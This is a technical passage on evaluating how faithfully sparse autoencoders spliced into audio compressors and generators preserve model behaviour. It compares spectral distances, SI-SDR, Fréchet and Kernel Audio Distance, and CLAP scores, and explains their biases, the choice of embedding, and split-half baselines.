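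If the whole clip is late, shifting it back before scoring solves the problem. But no single shift can undo phase changes that differ between frequencies, and some decoders produce these by design. The compressor in *AudioCodex* (Pasini, Nistal and colleagues, 2026) stores only the magnitudes and generates new phases from random noise when it decodes. The paper therefore leaves SI-SDR out of its evaluation but keeps spectral distances for comparisons with other compressors.

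The delayed tone's spectrogram is almost identical to the original's, so spectral distances handle this case well. But phase shouldn't be ignored altogether, because it matters for sharp attacks, accurate pitch and the stereo image, as Parker, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAME*. Suppose a splice inverts the waveform of a stereo clip's right channel. Each channel's spectrogram stays the same, but a singer in the center of the mix disappears when a phone adds the two channels together. Computing the distance on the sum and difference of the channels, as Stable Audio Open's training loss does, would catch this error. Parker and colleagues also add terms that compare how phase changes from one frame or frequency to the next.

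### A semitone and an octave

With frames of 8,192 samples, each tone produces a peak about 22 Hz wide, so the peaks of a 440 Hz tone and one a semitone higher, at 466 Hz, don't overlap. Shifting the tone up by that semitone therefore makes the first term of the multi-resolution distance √2, or about 1.41, for this frame length. Shifting it a whole octave, to 880 Hz, gives the same value. Deleting the tone gives 1, a smaller distance than for a note one semitone off.

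The spectral distance compares each frequency only with the same frequency in the other clip, so once two peaks no longer overlap, it makes no difference how far apart they are. Shorter frames help because they blur the peaks. With 64-sample frames, the peaks at 440 and 466 Hz nearly coincide, while the one at 880 Hz is visibly different.

Turian and Henry (2020), in *I'm Sorry for Your Loss*, tested how much this blurring helps. In each of 1,000 trials they took two random pure tones with different pitches and volumes, moved the second one further from the first in pitch, and checked whether the distance increased. They then did the same for volume. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. (A semitone is 100 cents.)

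| Distance | Pitch, 30 cents further | Pitch, 600 cents further | Volume, 2 dB further | Volume, 10 dB further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single spectrogram | 57% | 70% | 52% | 51% |
| Mel spectrogram | 48% | 58% | 54% | 55% |
| Multi-scale | 91% | 98% | 53% | 53% |
| Multi-scale, logarithmic | 67% | 88% | 73% | 78% |

A spectral distance that used several frame lengths nearly solved the pitch problem for pure tones, but it was close to chance on volume when the pitches differed. Taking logarithms improved the volume results but worsened the pitch results.

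Later work on more realistic sounds is less encouraging. In *Sound Matching with a Differentiable Karplus-Strong Algorithm*, Tablas de Paula, Marttila and colleagues (2026) used a synthesizer that imitates a plucked string. They started it from 250 wrong settings and checked whether the gradient of a multi-scale distance pointed towards the settings of a target note. For volume and decay, the gradient always pointed the right way in their main implementation. For pitch, it did so in 68% of cases when the starting values covered the whole range, and in 58% when they lay within 10% of the target. For the time of the pluck, the figures were 51% and 55%, barely better than chance.

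They also tried a distance designed for moved notes. It treats each frame's spectrum as a pile of energy and measures the cost of moving one pile onto the other along the frequency axis:

W² = ∫₀¹ ( F⁻¹(u) − F̂⁻¹(u) )² du

where F⁻¹(u) is the frequency below which a share u of the spectrum lies. For pure tones, this is simply the squared difference in frequency, so the octave costs nearly 300 times as much as the semitone. On the plucked string, however, it pointed the right way for pitch in only 55% and 51% of cases. Tablas de Paula and colleagues suspect that this is because changing the pitch of their string also changes how long it rings. With five plucks in a clip, no combination of distance and implementation pointed all five times in the right direction in more than 4.1% of cases.

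A splice test doesn't follow gradients, so these failures matter less for scoring than for training. But a distance that can rise as a note moves closer to its correct pitch can also rank two spliced clips in the wrong order. Changing the formula may not help in general. *Evaluating Sound Similarity Metrics for Differentiable, Iterative Sound-Matching* (2025) ran 300 trials for each of 16 pairings of a synthesizer with a distance, and its measures included listening scores. It recommends tailoring the distance to the kind of synthesis rather than using one for everything.

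### Faint hiss and missing instruments

The logarithm causes a different problem in quiet passages. Suppose half the cells of a spectrogram are nearly silent, with magnitudes 100 dB below the loudest cell, and a splice adds a hiss that raises them to 80 dB below. The hiss is still very quiet, but it makes each of these magnitudes ten times larger, so their natural logarithms rise by 2.3 and the average change over all cells is 1.15. A second splice removes a soft flute that occupied 2% of the cells at 30 dB below the loudest, leaving near-silence in its place. The logarithm changes by 8.1 in each of those cells, but the average over all cells is only 0.16, so the hiss adds seven times as much to the distance as the missing flute.

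Most implementations add a small constant to the magnitudes before taking the logarithm, and the choice of constant can reverse this ranking:

| Constant (loudest cell = 1) | Cost of the hiss | Cost of losing the flute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Parker and colleagues describe the same trade-off in training. A tiny constant lets near-silent cells dominate, while a large one sets a threshold unrelated to the clip's loudness. To avoid both problems, they divide the magnitudes by their overall spread and then add 1.

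Without the logarithm, the flute adds far more to the distance than the hiss, but a small change in a loud drum adds much more than either. SDR has the same weakness because it sums energy over the whole clip. *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that one brief distortion can also skew SI-SDR for an entire recording. A click lasting a hundredth of a second lowers an otherwise perfect clip's score to 10 dB if it has a tenth of the clip's energy.

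### Splicing just before the decoder

Despite these problems, waveform and spectral distances are reasonable when no sampling follows the splice, because the decoder then turns each latent into one sound. Any difference between the sounds produced with and without the SAE comes from the SAE.

The SAEs in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* meet this condition, because they rebuild the latents that go straight into the decoders of Stable Audio Open, DiffRhythm, EnCodec and WavTokenizer. Paek, Zang and colleagues trained them on about 31 hours of chorales, singing, drums, guitar and piano, and tried between 2,048 and 16,384 directions. A fidelity test would need only three steps:

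1. Encode a recording to get its latent z, and pass z through the SAE to get ẑ.
2. Decode both latents.
3. Compare the two decoded sounds.

Paek and colleagues don't report a spectral distance or SDR for the decoded audio. The only reconstruction measure they define is the squared error between z and ẑ in the training loss. They say that larger SAEs consistently reconstruct better but give no figures. Their numerical results concern sparsity and how well simple classifiers can predict acoustic properties from the sparse code. The classifiers' accuracy was 75% to 87% for pitch and 17% to 46% for timbre, measured as brightness.

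These accuracies show that the code contains information about pitch, but not that the decoded reconstruction sounds right. The squared error doesn't show that either, because the decoder may amplify some errors while others barely affect its output. *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026) reports both spectral distance and similarity in Stable Audio Open's latent space for a similar reason, since two sounds can differ acoustically and still have similar latents.

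The missing audio scores matter more partly because the SAEs may not have been very sparse. For EnCodec, the reported sparsity was as low as 0.55. If this is the share of zeros in the code, even the smallest SAE had more than 900 directions active at once. The vector it had to rebuild has only 128 numbers in the standard EnCodec. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses SAEs to steer age, gender and accent in speech, allows 13 active directions out of 1,280 for EnCodec. Good reconstruction is much harder to achieve with 13 active directions than with 900.

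Paek and colleagues also rescale every sparse code to the same overall size, so two latents whose codes differ only in size get identical reconstructions. This may lose some information about loudness, and SI-SDR would not measure any part of the error that is a constant change in volume.

Audio produced with the SAE should be compared with the decoded version of z rather than with the recording, because the compressor makes errors too. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) scores its compressor by STFT distance, mel distance and SI-SDR on 881 general recordings and 446 music tracks. On clean speech, *SoloSpeech* (2025) reports an SI-SDR of 17.1 dB for the Stable Audio compressor, so the error has about 2% of the signal's energy. If an SAE adds an independent error with 1% of the signal's energy, the score against the recording falls to 15.3 dB. The score against the decoded z is 20 dB, which measures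 the SAE's effect. The compressor's own score is still a useful reference for judging whether the SAE's error is large or small relative to the error users already accept.

In *SoloSpeech*, the measures also disagree about a single compressor. Its SI-SDR was worse on speech mixed with noise (14.6 dB) than on clean speech, but its mel distance was better (0.147 versus 0.231). One likely reason is that clean speech has near-silent gaps, where the logarithm in the mel distance exaggerates tiny errors, and noise fills those gaps.

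A perfect score in this test would apply only to the compressor's representation, not to the generator's internal layers. Paek and colleagues also studied DiffRhythm while it generated music from 500 prompts, using 32 steps for each. They passed the latent at every step through the SAE and the classifiers, and found that pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness. But they read the sparse codes without putting the reconstructions back into the generator.

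The SAE may also work less well on generated latents than on encoded recordings. *AudioGAR* (2026) treats the two as different distributions and retrains the decoder to handle latents closer to the generator's. Researchers could test the SAE on generated latents by generating a clip with DiffRhythm, passing the final latent through the SAE, and decoding both the original and the reconstructed latent. No sampling follows the splice here either, so the same distances apply.

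### When sampling follows the splice

If the splice is inside the generator, an early error can lead to a different but equally good clip, yet these distances penalize every difference. In *VampNet*, which presents a music generator that fills in missing codec tokens, Flores García, Seetharaman and colleagues (2023) consider mel distance useful for judging compression but not generation, because a generated clip needn't match the original one to one. They evaluate generation with the Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares sets of clips.

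Their results show why. They took 2,000 ten-second excerpts, deleted most of the tokens, and let VampNet fill the gaps. For a baseline, they replaced some of the original tokens with random ones. When the remaining tokens carried 200 bits per second or less, VampNet's versions and the random-token versions had about the same mel distance from the original music, but the random-token versions had a much worse Fréchet Audio Distance. The mel distance couldn't separate a plausible variation on the music from corrupted audio. It was informative only at 600 bits per second or more, when VampNet had enough of the original to reproduce it.

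*Efficient Autoregressive Audio Modeling via Next-Scale Prediction* (2024) follows the same division. It reports mel distance for its compressor but not for its generator.

A spectral distance can even give bad clips better scores than good ones. Suppose the magnitude in a spectrogram cell has variance v across valid clips. If the spliced model produces a valid clip unrelated to the original, the expected squared difference in that cell is 2v. If it produces the average magnitude every time, the expected difference is only v. A dull clip with all the detail averaged out therefore scores better than a good one. The same thing happens in training. *Fast, High-Quality and Parameter-Efficient Articulatory Synthesis using Differentiable DSP* (2024) notes that using a multi-scale spectral loss alone often produces muffled sound.

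Dividing by the distance between two seeds, as in the ratio r, doesn't remove this bias. With a root-mean-square distance between spectrograms, the averaged clip gets r = √(v/2v), or about 0.71. The splice preserved nothing specific to that seed, but this value makes it look as though it preserved some of what the seed determined.

A very small spectral distance is still good evidence after sampling, because two unrelated clips would almost never match so closely. For a latent-diffusion generator, researchers can avoid the problem by splicing in the SAE only at the last denoising step. Both runs then have the same latent up to that point. If they also share any noise that the sampler or decoder adds afterwards, the distance measures the effect of that single splice, but not the effect of splicing at earlier steps.

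## Fréchet Audio Distance and other comparisons of whole sets of outputs

Comparing whole sets of clips avoids penalizing a spliced generator for turning a prompt and seed into a different but equally good clip. The usual measure is the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), the audio version of the FID scores in *TIDE*. FAD can give good evidence of distribution-level fidelity for the properties that its embedding captures, but only if researchers choose the right reference set.

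### Computing the distance

An embedding is the vector that a pretrained network assigns to a clip. Similar sounds tend to get nearby vectors, so a set of clips becomes a cloud of points, and FAD compares the position and shape of two clouds. For a splice, the procedure is:

1. Generate one set of clips with the original model and one with the spliced model, using the same prompts but different seeds.
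2. Run every clip through the pretrained network to get its embeddings.
3. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set. The covariance matrix records how much each number in the embedding varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together.
4. Put these into the formula

FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the embedding is a single number with standard deviation σ, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Suppose the original model's clips have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the spliced model's have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2. The distance is then 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

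With longer embeddings, FAD also responds to changes in the correlations between properties. Suppose one number in the embedding tracks tempo and another tracks loudness, both with variance 1. In the original model's clips, fast music tends to be loud, with a correlation of 0.8, while in the spliced model's clips tempo and loudness are uncorrelated. The FAD is 0.42, even though the means and variances are the same.

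Papers print different formulas for FAD. *KAD* (Chung, Eu and colleagues, 2025) calls the expression above FAD², so FAD is its square root and the distance of 0.13 would become 0.36. *SsgCaps* (2026), which presents a dataset for testing sound-scene generators, prints the first term without the square, so the distance would be 0.34.

*Fréchet Audio Distance* (Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues, 2018) introduced FAD, an adaptation of FID for scoring systems that clean up amateur music recordings. FAD used VGGish, a sound classifier trained on YouTube videos, to turn each second of audio into 128 numbers. Any change to a clip's speed or pitch, however small, gave a low signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), whereas FAD generally grew with the size of the change. Researchers then used FAD to evaluate music generators such as MusicLM and MusicGen, with real music as the reference. *Adapting Frechet Audio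 Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (Gui, Gamper and colleagues, 2023) reported that VGGish suited music poorly and that networks trained on both audio and text worked better. Researchers now often report several versions. For example, *LiveAudio* (2026) gives three Fréchet distances for its video-to-audio generator.

### Real recordings or the original model's own clips

Published FAD scores normally measure quality, using the distance from generated clips to real recordings. Splicing in the autoencoder can change the model's behavior and still leave this distance unchanged, or even reduce it. Measuring fidelity requires using a set of clips from the original model as the reference.

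Here is an invented case with a one-number embedding and a standard deviation of 1 throughout. Real recordings have mean 0.

| | Mean | FAD to real recordings | FAD to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Splice A | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Splice B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Splice C | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Splice C is the most faithful of the three, and B changes the model far more than the others do. But with real recordings as the reference, A looks like an improvement, B looks harmless and C looks worst.

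In *AudioGAR*, retraining only the decoder of the generator AudioX improved its FAD to real music from 1.60 to 1.10. The retraining was meant to improve the score, but a spliced-in sparse autoencoder that lowered it in the same way would have failed to preserve the model's behavior.

Two distances to real recordings do put limits on the distance between the models, because the square root of FAD obeys the triangle inequality. If the original model's distance is a and the spliced model's is b, then

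|√a − √b| ≤ √FAD(original, spliced) ≤ √a + √b

The limits are usually too wide to help. In *TIDE*, the splice at the last block of PixArt-α raised FID to real photographs from 7.30 to 7.34. Even ignoring sampling error, the FID between the original and spliced images could be anything from almost zero to about 29. *TIDE* is the only SAE study described so far that reports a distance between sets of images for a plain splice, but unfortunately it doesn't compare the spliced images with the original model's. Huang and colleagues could have made this comparison without generating more images, because they already had both sets.

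Using the original model's clips as the reference also avoids having to find good recordings. Many papers take their reference from MusicCaps, a collection of ten-second YouTube excerpts with written descriptions. Gui and colleagues had GPT-4 extract quality labels from those descriptions, and it labeled 39% of the excerpts low in recording quality and 1% high. The mix of genres in the reference also affects the distances. In one test, the five excerpts with the lowest distances were all Western pop and rock when the reference was a small studio-quality set, but they included jazz and Latin music when the reference was more varied. When measuring fidelity, the spliced model should match the original even if the original makes noisy recordings of pop songs, so these traits are not faults in the reference.

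*InvFlowFD* (2026) proposes a music-quality measure that needs no reference set, on the grounds that FAD and its successors all require a large collection of clean audio. A splice test avoids this problem because the original model can generate as many reference clips as needed. A measure without a reference also couldn't show whether the splice changed anything.

### The score for two identical models

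Estimates of a mean and covariance contain sampling error, and FAD turns errors in either direction into positive distance. Two sets from the same model therefore get a score above zero. If the embedding has d independent numbers with variance 1, and each set contains N clips with one embedding each, the expected score is approximately

[ 2d + d(d + 1)/2 ] / N

when N is much larger than d. For 128 numbers and 1,000 clips per set, this gives 8.5, although the true distance is zero. Nearly all of it comes from the covariance matrices, which have 8,256 separate entries to estimate. With 10,000 clips the score falls to 0.85. Real embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so their bias has to be measured.

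Gui and colleagues tested this bias and found that FAD generally fell as they used more audio, but at different rates for different generators and embeddings. Two models can therefore get misleading scores even with the same number of clips. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, because papers on music generators often don't give the sample size. Chung and colleagues point out that a developer can also improve a model's score just by generating more clips.

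Gui and colleagues proposed a correction, FAD∞, which computes the score at several sample sizes N and extrapolates to an infinite sample. The bias is roughly proportional to 1/N, so the scores should lie near a straight line when plotted against 1/N. If the FAD is 2.0 with 1,000 embeddings and 1.2 with 5,000, extending the line to 1/N = 0 gives a FAD∞ of 1.0.

The samples are drawn with replacement from the test set. Drawing infinitely many times from a fixed set reproduces that set's mean and covariance, so the line should end near the ordinary FAD of the full set, with the full set's bias still included. Drawing subsets without replacement avoids this. The reference set should shrink along with the test set, or its sampling error will stay in the result. Drawing whole clips is also better than drawing separate windows of sound, because windows from the same clip resemble each other and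 carry less information than the same number of independent windows would.

For a splice test there is a simpler remedy, which is to measure the score that a perfect splice would get:

1. Generate two clips per prompt with the original model, using different seeds.
2. Put one clip from each pair in each half, at random, and compute the FAD between the halves.
3. Repeat step 2 with new random splits to see how much the score varies.
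4. Generate one clip per prompt with the spliced model, using fresh seeds, and compute the FAD between these clips and one of the halves.

This split-half score is the floor. If it ranges from 0.83 to 0.88 across twenty splits, a spliced model that scores 0.86 is indistinguishable from the original at this sample size, while one that scores 1.40 has clearly changed. Both halves need the same prompts, because differences between prompts would raise the floor and could hide damage.

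Fresh seeds also matter. If the spliced model reuses the original's seeds and reproduces most of its clips, the two sets share much of their sampling error, which cancels. The score can then fall well below the floor, which is a good sign for the splice but means the floor is no longer the right comparison.

Kilgour and colleagues compared 60 hours of undistorted music with 540 hours from the same collection and got a FAD of 0.2, roughly the lowest score to expect in that experiment. Barely audible noise gave scores of 0.2 to 0.3, so a score of 0.25 there could mean either slight noise or none. The 0.2 isn't purely sampling error, because the two parts contained different music.

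A score above the floor shows that the outputs changed, but not that anyone would hear the difference. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that even a statistically significant difference in an unbounded distance may not be perceptible. FAD has no natural scale, since multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies the score by 100. In Heigold, Variani and colleagues' *Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), a Google test suite, audio from the EnCodec compressor has a FAD of about 15,000 for clean English speech and 778,000 for general sounds. Other papers report scores below 1 for the same kind of test.

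Researchers can set the upper end of the scale with a large known change, such as mean ablation. They replace the activations at the splice site with their mean, generate a third set of clips, and measure its FAD to the original model's set. If the floor is 0.85, the splice scores 1.40, and mean ablation scores 11.85, the splice's excess over the floor is 5% of mean ablation's. As with the recovered fraction for text, researchers should report the raw scores next to this percentage.

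### Choosing the embedding

If a splice changes something that the embedding network doesn't represent, neither the embeddings nor the FAD changes. Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, measured how much this depends on the network's training. Using 2,620 speech recordings and 2,000 five-second environmental sounds, Jeong altered every clip in a set, computed the FAD between the altered and unaltered sets, and repeated this with six networks.

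The alterations fell into four groups. Mild changes shifted the pitch by one or two semitones or the tempo by 10%. Degradations added noise or reverberation, or cut the high frequencies. Source changes shifted the pitch by four or eight semitones, or altered the resonances so that the sound seemed to come from a different object or speaker. Order changes reversed the clip or shuffled pieces lasting 0.1 to 1 second.

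The networks' raw scores were hard to compare. Under the heaviest noise, FAD reached 148.8 with EnCodec but barely reached 1.0 with CLAP, a network trained on audio and text. Jeong therefore rescaled each score as log(1 + FAD) / log(1 + FAD_max), where FAD_max is that network's highest FAD in any of the tests. A high value in the table means a strong response, except in the mild-change column, which gives one minus the rescaled score, so a high value there means a weak response.

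| Network | Training task | Tolerance of mild changes | Response to degradation | Response to a changed source | Response to a changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Filling in masked audio | 0.645 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| EnCodec | Compression | 0.851 | 0.450 | 0.254 | 0.042 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Contrastive learning | 0.767 | 0.420 | 0.294 | 0.170 |
| VGGish | Classifying sounds | 0.580 | 0.380 | 0.445 | 0.140 |
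| CLAP | Matching audio and text | 0.694 | 0.309 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
| Whisper | Speech recognition | 0.889 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.495 |

Whisper is most sensitive to order and least sensitive to noise, which makes sense for a network that has to recognize the same words with or without background noise. A splice that added hiss to every clip could therefore pass a test with Whisper. EnCodec has nearly the opposite sensitivities, so a splice that scrambled the order of events could pass a test with EnCodec.

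Jeong considers VGGish's strong response to mild changes a fault. Raising every clip by one semitone gave a rescaled score of 0.36 with VGGish and 0.04 with Whisper, although listeners would accept both versions as natural. The complaint is fair when judging quality, but the sensitivity is useful when judging fidelity, because a splice that raises all of a model's music by a semitone has changed the model's behavior.

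The experiment used artificial distortions of speech and everyday sounds, with no music, generator or listeners, and a splice may damage several properties at once. But the differences are large enough that one FAD score from one network can't support a general claim that the outputs stayed the same.

Gui and colleagues computed a separate FAD for each MusicCaps excerpt, using VGGish with the whole collection as the reference. Four of the five highest-scoring excerpts were bagpipe music. They note that bagpipes were the easiest of 527 categories for a similar classifier to recognize, and suggest that very recognizable sounds may get unusual embeddings. If so, a splice that made bagpipes slightly more common could raise FAD more than a splice that ruined a less distinctive instrument.

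The choice of network can reverse a comparison. *AudioGAR* compared two kinds of AudioX output with real recordings from AudioCaps, a set of captioned everyday sounds. One was the recordings after the compressor had encoded and decoded them, and the other was clips that AudioX generated from the captions alone. The generated clips scored better on VGGish distance, at 1.61 against 3.49 for the decoded recordings, but worse with PANNs, another classifier, at 11.83 against 7.53.

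It therefore makes sense to use several networks, including one that responds to sound quality and one that responds to order. Researchers can also choose networks that respond to particular properties. *Measuring Audio Prompt Adherence with Distribution-based Embedding Distances* (2024) describes earlier work that used one network trained on pitch and another trained on instruments. Such networks would help identify what a splice had changed. Researchers need to name the network whenever they report one of these scores. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) concludes that the quality of 22 instrumental text-to-music systems can't be compared from their published results, partly because the papers use different metrics and embeddings.

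### Different sets with the same mean and covariance

FAD measures the distance between two Gaussian distributions, but the embeddings of a generator's clips may not be Gaussian. Suppose a generator makes only two clips, equally often, with embeddings +1 and −1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Now suppose that splicing in a sparse autoencoder changes the embeddings to a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Most of the new clips have embeddings between −1 and +1, where the original generator made none, but the FAD is exactly zero.

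The Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), which Chung and colleagues proposed in 2025, can detect such changes. It starts from a similarity between two embeddings,

k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / (2σ²) )

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as distant, and Chung and colleagues use the median distance between clips in the reference set. The score compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

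KAD = 1000 × ( E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y) )

Here x and x′ are different clips from one set, and y and y′ are different clips from the other. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages have the same expected value, so the expected score is zero. If the distributions differ in any way that the embedding captures, the expected score is positive. In the two-clip example with σ = 1, KAD is 44.

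KAD also has no sample-size bias, because its averages leave out comparisons of a clip with itself. For two identical models, the expected score is zero at any sample size. Individual scores still vary around zero and can be negative, so the split-half test remains useful for measuring their spread. Chung and colleagues report that KAD stabilizes with fewer clips than FAD, takes less computation for long embeddings, and agrees better with listeners' judgments. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues had already proposed the same kind of replacement for images in *Rethinking FID* (2024), after finding that FID gave inconsistent results at different sample sizes.

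But KAD isn't better at everything. Its similarity can't fall below zero, so a clip that is already far from the reference set adds almost nothing more to the score by moving further away. That makes KAD weak at detecting rare, severe failures. Suppose the original model's embeddings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and consider two splices:

| Effect of the splice | FAD | KAD (σ = 1) |
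|---|---|---|
| Every clip moves by 0.42 | 0.18 | 33 |
| 1% of clips become hiss, at 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

FAD is the same for a small change to every clip as for hiss in one of every hundred clips, but KAD is about 200 times higher for the small change. A user might well prefer the small change to the occasional hiss. Calculating both distances on the same embeddings takes little compute, and a disagreement between them is informative.

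Scoring each clip separately can also help find rare failures. A ten-second clip gives about ten VGGish embeddings, and researchers can use their mean and covariance to compute the clip's FAD to the original model's set. With so few embeddings, the score is heavily biased and its absolute value means little, but it can rank clips of equal length. A listener can then check the worst ones. Gui and colleagues suggest using per-clip scores to find distorted, noisy or non-musical clips.

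### Short windows and long pieces

VGGish processes audio in windows of 0.96 seconds. The usual procedure pools the windows from all clips before computing the mean and covariance, which discards information about their order and which clip each came from.

Suppose half of the original model's clips are solo piano and the other half are solo drums. After a splice, every clip starts with piano and switches to drums halfway through. The pooled windows are almost the same as before, apart from the few that straddle a switch, so the FAD is close to zero even though no clip sounds like any of the original clips.

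Averaging each clip's embeddings before pooling would detect this. If piano has an embedding of +1 and drums −1, the original clips have averages of +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1, while the spliced clips all average 0, so the FAD becomes 1. But an average still can't distinguish piano followed by drums from drums followed by piano.

Some networks keep information about order even after averaging, because each of their vectors depends on the surrounding sound. Jeong averaged both Whisper and EnCodec vectors over time, and only Whisper responded strongly to shuffling. Longer windows also help. The two CLAP models that Gui and colleagues tested have windows of 7 and 10 seconds, which may be long enough to detect a broken phrase but not a missing chorus in a three-minute song.

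Next-token loss is also weak here, so an SAE that lost the model's information about musical form could pass both tests.

### A splice that swaps two prompts

A generator might make 500 clips for the prompt "rain" and 500 for "dog barking". If a splice makes it produce barking for "rain" and rain for "dog barking", without changing how either kind of clip sounds, the full set still has 500 clips of each kind. FAD and KAD would then both be zero, apart from sampling error, even though every clip is wrong for its prompt.

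The same thing can happen less dramatically in speech. *A Survey of Deep Learning Audio Generation Methods* (2024) notes that text-to-speech output can have a low FAD without matching its input text. But Jeong argues that FAD captures agreement with prompts, because clips that don't match their prompts move the mean of the set. This is true if the errors point in the same direction, as when every request for rain produces barking, but errors that cancel out leave the mean unchanged.

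One solution is to compare the two models separately for each prompt. KAD works better than FAD for this because its errors average out over prompts. A study could generate 20 clips for each of 500 prompts, compute KAD for each prompt, and average the results. The bandwidth has to be the same for all prompts so that the scores are on the same scale. With only 20 clips per prompt, FAD would be mostly bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

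Another solution is to include the prompt in the embedding. Suppose the prompt is coded as +1 for "rain" and −1 for "dog barking", and the clip's embedding is +1 for rain and −1 for barking. The two numbers are always equal in the original model but always have opposite signs in the spliced model. The FAD of the clips alone is 0, but the FAD of the prompt-clip pairs is 4, because the correlation has changed from 1 to −1. For real prompts, researchers could concatenate a text embedding and an audio embedding into one vector.

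*Piano2Pop* (2026), which turns piano recordings into full pop productions, uses a measure of this kind. It mixes each piano recording with its production and embeds the mix as a single sound. It then compares the set of mixes, C, with correctly matched reference pairs R and deliberately mismatched pairs R′:

APA = ½ + ( d(C, R′) − d(C, R) ) / ( 2 d(R, R′) )

where d is a Fréchet distance. The score is 1 if the mixes match the correct pairs and 0 if they match the mismatched ones. In a splice test, R would hold the original model's prompts and outputs, and R′ the same prompts with the outputs shuffled. The spliced model's pairs would then score close to 1 only if its clips still went with their prompts in the way the original's did.

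### Reconstruction FAD

Papers on audio compression often report reconstruction FAD (rFAD), the distance between a set of recordings and the same recordings after the compressor has encoded and decoded them. In *AudioCodex*, Pasini and colleagues computed rFAD on 5,000 ten-second clips in each of four categories: separate instrument tracks, full music, speech and general sounds. They also trained a small generator on each compressor's latents and measured the FAD between its 1.5-second outputs and real audio. Lower values are better for both measures.

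| Compressor | rFAD, VGGish | rFAD, CLAP | Mel distance | FAD of generated clips, VGGish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 0.601 | 0.044 | 0.057 | not tested |
| Music2Latent | 0.943 | 0.233 | 0.090 | 5.241 |
| CoDiCodec | 0.304 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 5.065 |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.151 | 0.155 | 0.068 | 9.518 |
| AudioCodex, 128 numbers per frame | 0.773 | 0.098 | 0.071 | 3.696 |
| AudioCodex, 512 numbers per frame | 0.544 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 6.259 |

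Fréchet Audio Distance can rank the same compressors differently depending on the embedding model used to compute it. With VGGish, CoDiCodec scores much better than DAC, but with CLAP, DAC scores much better than all the others. Stable Audio Open's compressor comes last with VGGish but beats Music2Latent with CLAP. A reader who saw results from only one embedding model could be fairly confident, but wrong, about which compressor preserves audio best.

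The same calculation would suit the SAEs that Paek, Zang and colleagues trained on compressor latents, with one set of clips decoded through the SAE and the other without it. A perfect SAE would make the two sets identical and the score exactly zero, so no split-half floor is needed. For the same reason, an rFAD of 0.3 isn't comparable with a FAD of 0.3 between sets that a generator made from different seeds.

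Each decoded clip here has a matching original, and a set distance also ignores this pairing. Heigold and colleagues report the average squared difference between the embeddings of each original and its reconstruction, alongside FAD and KAD. Unlike rFAD, this paired error would reveal an SAE that swapped two recordings. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) notes that FAD and kernel distances can also compare a single clip with its reference, because one clip usually yields many embeddings.

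A low rFAD can't replace a test with the sparse autoencoder spliced into the generator. In the two AudioCodex rows, the larger latent reconstructs audio better but leads to worse generated clips. *AudioGAR* found that for the generator Tango on MusicCaps, the PANNs distance to real recordings was 2.18 for reconstructions and 46.80 for generated clips.

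## CLAP scores and other measures of agreement with the prompt

The CLAP score measures how well each audio clip matches its own prompt. It would therefore fall if a splice swapped the outputs of two prompts, a change that can leave the Fréchet Audio Distance at zero. In a splice test, the score shows whether the spliced model's clips fit their prompts as well as the original model's do, but not whether the two models make the same clips.

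No audio study described so far reports CLAP scores for a plain splice. The closest result is that prompt scores dropped for Huang and colleagues' spliced image generators. The evidence on CLAP comes from ordinary generators, steering and sound effects.

### How CLAP learns to match sound and text

CLAP stands for contrastive language-audio pretraining. It is a training method, and researchers have used it to make several models, including LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP. Each has an audio encoder and a text encoder, which turn clips and captions into embeddings of the same length. Hadjeres, Ferras and colleagues (2026), in *Woosh*, describe how they trained their own version for a sound-effect generator at Sony AI:

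1. Take a batch of 448 ten-second clips with their captions.
2. Compute the similarity s_ij between every clip i and every caption j, about 200,000 values in all.
3. Adjust both encoders so that each clip is more similar to its own caption than to the other 447, and each caption is more similar to its own clip.

With N for the number of pairs in the batch, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

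The first logarithm is the log-probability of picking the right caption for clip i, and the second is the log-probability of picking the right clip for caption i. The constant τ, here 0.2, sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects these probabilities. Encoders that couldn't match clips to captions would have a loss of ln 448, or about 6.1.

After training, the CLAP score of a clip with embedding a for a prompt with embedding p is their cosine similarity:

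CLAP score = (a · p) / (‖a‖ ‖p‖)

The CLAP score runs from −1 to 1, though some papers replace negative values with zero. MuQ-MuLan, a model for music, also embeds clips and text in a shared space, so the same formula works with its embeddings. Staniszewski and colleagues use MuQ-MuLan, which they call MuQ, alongside CLAP in their steering study.

### The same typical clip for every seed

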